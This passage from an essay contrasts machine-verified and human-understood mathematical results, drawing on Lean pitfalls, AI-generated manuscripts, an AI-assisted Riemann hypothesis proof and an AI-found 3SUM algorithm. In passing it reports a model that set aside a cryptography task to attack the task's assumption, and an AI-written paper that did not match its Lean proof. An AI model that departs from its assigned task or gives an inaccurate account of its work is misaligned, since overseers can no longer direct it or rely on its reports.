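A machine-checked proof establishes only the formal statement in the code. Noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a company blog post, lists three things that the kernel doesn't cover: whether the proof adds axioms of its own, whether it bypasses any of the checking, and whether the formal statement says what its author meant. Software can help with the first two, but someone who knows the subject has to judge the third.

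It is easy to make a mistake in the statement to be proved. If a user tells Lean that *a* and *b* are natural numbers, which can't be negative, then 2 − 3 equals 0. Lean will therefore accept a proof that *a* − *b* is never below zero, which is false of ordinary subtraction. In May 2025, *MENTA v6* (González, 2025) announced code about a condition equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the zeta function. The code contained no "sorry", the word that marks a gap in a Lean proof. Five minutes later, another user pointed to a line that labelled the zeta function a stub, or placeholder, so whatever the code proved may not have been about the zeta function.

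Experts can also disagree about whether a theorem is the one people wanted. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that it had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, and described this as part of a famous prize problem. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist, objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* (2026) that the official description of the problem does not accept the weak kind of existence that OpenAI proved unless the proof also establishes further properties. A proof checker can't settle that objection, which concerns the choice of statement rather than any step of the proof.

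### Two earlier proofs

Mathematicians relied on proofs that no one person could check long before AI systems wrote any. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ, using a computer to check more cases than any human could survey. Heidari and Mohseni recount that mathematicians then debated whether Appel and Haken had proved the theorem or merely shown it to be true.

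In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, the mathematician William Thurston attributes the controversy to people's desire to understand the proof as well as know that the theorem was true. He thinks it had little to do with doubts about the proof.

Mathematicians could understand much of Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem. Appel and Haken listed arrangements of regions and showed that every map must contain at least one of them. A computer helped to show that none of these arrangements could appear in a smallest map needing five colours. So there is no smallest such map, and therefore no such map at all. Someone who follows this argument can explain why the theorem holds while relying on the computer for the cases. Heidari and Mohseni think mathematicians came to accept the proof partly because people had devised this strategy and could understand both it and the program.

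The classification of finite simple groups lists the building blocks of all finite groups, which describe symmetry. These building blocks are roughly like the prime numbers that make up whole numbers. The proof that the list is complete fills more than 10,000 pages, in hundreds of articles by about a hundred authors. Experts announced in the early 1980s that the proof was finished, but one part had a serious gap that Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled only in 2004, with about 1,200 more pages.

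Joshua Habgood-Coote and Fenner Tanswell argue in *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration* (2023) that any good account of how people know this theorem has to be irreducibly social. That seems right, since a mathematician who uses the theorem relies on many specialists to have done their parts properly. The paper is mainly about knowledge, so it doesn't show that the specialists jointly *understand* why the list is complete. But someone understood each part when they wrote it, and others could question that person.

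People understood the strategy behind the proof of the four-colour theorem but couldn't survey all the cases. They also understood the parts of the proof classifying the finite simple groups, though hardly anyone could survey the whole. An AI system may produce a proof that follows no strategy devised by a person and has no part that any person has understood.

### The manuscripts of October 2026

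On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. In most cases, then, people contributed the question but none of the strategy.

Many of OpenAI's AI-generated math manuscripts came with proofs written in Lean, which a computer can check, but people would have to check the rest. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned that some of the manuscripts without Lean proofs could contain errors. The company soon withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had a Lean proof.

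Mathematicians also found the work hard to read. The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes recent papers from AI companies as "almost impenetrable to human minds". OpenAI has promised to fund workshops on understanding the major results. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) quotes the company's commitment to better exposition in future releases.

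One result suggests that readable papers help people understand AI proofs. An AI model proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis in a 199-page paper, which people edited for readability. Jonathan Keating of Oxford understood enough of it to tell the Hindustan Times, in *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026), that the proof combines many ideas that mathematicians had "toyed with" but never put together.

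A readable paper may not describe the proof that the computer checked. In September, OpenAI released a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge compared the paper with the Lean code and found that they didn't match. Hansen still thinks the code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. A mathematician could therefore understand every page of the paper without understanding the proof that Lean checked. She could also miss an error in the paper because she thought Lean had checked it.

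### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed that certain zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line. If so, the prime numbers are spread along the number line about as regularly as they could be. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved it. They had worked on the proof for about six weeks, and it was some 17 million lines of Lean. Reading one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, a person would need almost 24 years to finish it.

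The next day, a joint statement by the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, confirmed that the proof was correct. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that several independent checkers accepted the proof, that it used no unproven assumptions, and that its formal statement matched the original hypothesis. But a later Hindustan Times article reported that nobody outside Alpöge's team had yet announced a comparison of the formal statement with the original. That comparison takes much less work than reading the proof. Mathlib already had a formal statement of the hypothesis, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it.

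According to *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (Hindustan Times, 2026), Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps. Alpöge admitted in a footnote that he was not yet expert in Claude's parts of the argument and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". Claude had also written a description in ordinary language, but it was more than 250,000 pages long, and Alpöge decided not to release it.

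Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped verify the result, said that mathematicians "just don't know what the proof is". James Maynard of Oxford was nearly certain that the proof was correct, but few people had doubted the hypothesis. "We really wanted to know why it was true," he said. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) quotes an earlier interview, from March, in which Terence Tao said that mathematicians prize such problems partly because they expect a solution to require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between old kinds. Nobody can yet say whether this proof contains either.

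Mathematicians disagree about whether Alpöge should have released the proof. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to publish a proof that he didn't fully understand. Frank Calegari of Chicago defended him, writing "Now the work on RH can begin," and likened the proof to a volume in a library that holds every possible book. In his comparison, Alpöge had found the right volume and taken it off the shelf, without claiming to have written it in the usual sense.

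Both responses treat understanding as the goal but differ over whether it must come before publication. Calegari's seems more sensible, provided the author is as open as Alpöge was about what he doesn't understand, because other people can't start explaining a proof they haven't seen. They may also come to understand the hypothesis by another route. Alpöge expects someone to find a simpler argument that makes most of his unnecessary, and mathematicians are still reading a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI.

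### How one machine-made proof became graspable

A result from October on two standard problems in computer science shows what explaining can achieve. The first problem, 3SUM, is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. The second, all-pairs shortest paths, is to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of *n* points. The textbook methods take about *n*² and *n*³ steps respectively, and researchers had come to assume that no method could do substantially better.

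*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) disproves both assumptions by reducing the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. The result matters because it overturns a belief about what is possible. For a list of a million numbers, the first improvement saves only about 1% of the steps, before counting overheads that the paper describes as enormous.

An internal Anthropic model found the algorithm. An employee had asked it to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions, but it instead found an attack on the assumption behind them, with no human input after the initial task. Anthropic then showed the algorithm to the two computer scientists. They rewrote the presentation for nonexperts and replaced one part of the argument with links between problems that researchers already knew. They also left out slightly faster but much more complicated versions.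 Anthropic had a model certify the main results in Lean only after they had finished the paper.

The central idea is a way to multiply two tables of numbers when only some entries of the answer are needed. One can calculate those entries separately, or use a fast method that calculates the whole table. The new algorithm starts from a fast method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982 and skips every operation that none of the wanted entries depends on. Although each wanted entry depends on many intermediate results, the entries share most of them, so the algorithm can skip much of the work.

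Karingula and Lovett (2026), in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, make the sharing easier to see. Suppose that a wanted entry is *p*₁*q*₁ + *p*₂*q*₂. Set *p*₃ = 0 and *q*₃ = −*q*₁ − *q*₂, and choose any numbers for *x*₁, *x*₂, *y*₁, *y*₂ and *y*₃. Then the entry equals

(*x*₁ + *p*₁)(*y*₁ + *q*₁) + (*x*₁ + *p*₂)(*y*₂ + *q*₂) + (*x*₁ + *p*₃)(*y*₃ + *q*₃)
+ (*x*₂ − *p*₁)*y*₁ + (*x*₂ − *p*₂)*y*₂ + (*x*₂ − *p*₃)*y*₃
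− (*x*₁ + *x*₂)(*y*₁ + *y*₂ + *y*₃)

For example, 2 × 4 + 3 × 5 is 23. If every *x* and *y* is 1, the first six products add up to 29 and the last is 6, and subtracting it leaves 23. If *x*₁ is 10 instead, the first six add up to 56 and the last is 33, which again leaves 23.

Seven multiplications replace the original two, but since the *x*s and *y*s can be anything, one can choose them so that the first six products also help calculate other entries. If each of these products serves *k* entries, an entry needs on average only 6/*k* shared products plus one of its own. When *k* is 81, the smallest value the proof allows, that is about 1.07 multiplications instead of two. The algorithm repeats this process on smaller and smaller pieces of the tables, so the savings compound.

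A reader who has grasped this can say what would happen if things were different. If each product served only six entries, for example, the average would be 6/6 + 1, or two multiplications, and the trick would save nothing. Alman and Vassilevska Williams can answer harder questions, and they explain why their method needs one side of each table to be very short and why it gives no faster way to tell whether three points in a plane lie on a line. They also adapted the algorithm to answer queries that arrive one at a time, and used it to refute three further conjectures in some cases. That is close to Hills's test of drawing a similar conclusion from a similar reason.

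The two computer scientists were unusually well prepared because they had tried similar approaches with other formulas and failed. The new idea also builds on methods published decades earlier, and it fits into one section of a paper. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis may not be so easy to shorten. But AI systems did help with the explaining. Alman and Vassilevska Williams used Claude for writing and checking details, and Karingula and Lovett used a large group of AI agents to look for simplifications.

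### Verified and understood findings

Heidari and Mohseni distinguish these cases with two terms. A *verified finding* is a claim whose correctness someone has checked by methods the community accepts, such as replication or a proof checker. An *understood finding* is a verified finding that members of the community can also explain, defend and contest. The Riemann hypothesis is so far only a verified finding, while the results on 3SUM and shortest paths are understood ones.

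They expect AI systems to verify findings faster than people can understand them, so they propose four rules for managing the gap:

1. *Labelling.* A paper that reports a result found by AI should state whether any human can explain why the result holds. Anthropic's documentation for another proof comes close. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* (2026) quotes its warning that "No human mathematician has checked the proof." Heidari and Mohseni's label would tell readers more, because someone can check a proof line by line without being able to explain the result.
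2. *Dependence.* An argument that relies on a finding nobody understands should say so. Mathematicians already do something similar when they write "assuming the Riemann hypothesis". They can now drop the assumption, but under this rule they would still mention that nobody can explain the proof.
3. *Building understanding.* Turning a verified finding into an understood one counts as research, so funders should pay for it and institutions should give credit for it. Karingula and Lovett's paper would qualify, although its exponents are weaker than those already published.
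4. *Priority.* This work should go first to findings whose failure would be costly or hard to reverse, findings on which many others depend, and findings that affect people's choices about what to pursue. The Riemann hypothesis belongs near the top because so much other mathematics depends on it.

Heidari and Mohseni would let research skip the work of understanding in emergencies, but only under strict conditions. The stakes must be exceptional, the people affected or their representatives must decide democratically, the researchers must disclose what they skipped, and explaining the results later must be a priority.

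Many mathematicians had already endorsed similar values. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), published in June with the support of the International Mathematical Union, says that proofs provide both certainty and an understanding of why their conclusions are true. It warns that automation could cause a permanent loss of understanding, and says that professional organisations might require human descriptions of the central arguments that automated tools produce. Alman and Vassilevska Williams's paper would meet such a requirement, but Alpöge's release would not until someone can write the description.

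### Whether correct results are enough

One could reply that people who use mathematics only need it to be correct. Ortmann's argument that scientists may rely on AI systems of proven reliability seems especially strong here because a proof checker makes errors in a proof very unlikely. Mathematicians also use theorems without following their proofs, and Karingula and Lovett themselves take several earlier results as "black boxes".

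The reply is right about use, as Heidari and Mohseni accept. It also weakens their argument that understanding helps a community correct mistakes, because a human reader is unlikely to find a false step in a proof that several kernels have accepted.

But mathematicians use proofs for more than confirming theorems. *Epistemic Value of Proof* describes an argument that ordinary proofs contain knowledge of the subject that purely formal ones lack. The extra results that Alman and Vassilevska Williams obtained are good evidence for this, since they came from knowing how the algorithm worked and not just that it was correct. The example shows that a certificate of correctness leaves out something useful, but not that people must do this work, since an AI system might have found those results too.

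### Decisions without a formal statement

The hospital could sometimes use a proof checker. If programmers described the new dosing software and its limits in Lean, an AI system might prove that no input leads to a dose above the limit. The overseer would then examine one statement instead of 200 steps.

She would have to examine the statement closely. Suppose the statement is that a dose never exceeds the limit for the patient's recorded kidney function. The old program could satisfy this, because it recorded a normal value when a test was late. A better statement would require a measured result before the program calculates any dose. To see the difference, she or someone she relies on must already understand how the overdoses happened, so the checker doesn't remove the need for understanding.

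Most of her decisions have no such statement. Lean can't establish whether late results caused last year's overdoses, whether doctors will answer the new alerts in time, or whether the delay is worth the added safety. She needs records, tests and other people's judgment for these questions, and none of them gives the certainty of a proof.

Heidari and Mohseni's rules would still be useful, because they don't depend on how someone verified a finding. The hospital could record that the new program passed its tests but that nobody on the staff can explain why it is safe. If the children's ward later adopted the same code, the warning would also appear in that ward's records. Staff would work on explaining the dosing software before the software that orders stationery.

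They also have less time than mathematicians do. The Riemann hypothesis will still be true even if nobody can explain the proof for another ten years. But a dosing program that passed every test this year may become dangerous when the laboratory buys a new machine, and the staff are much more likely to foresee this if someone understands why the program was safe before.
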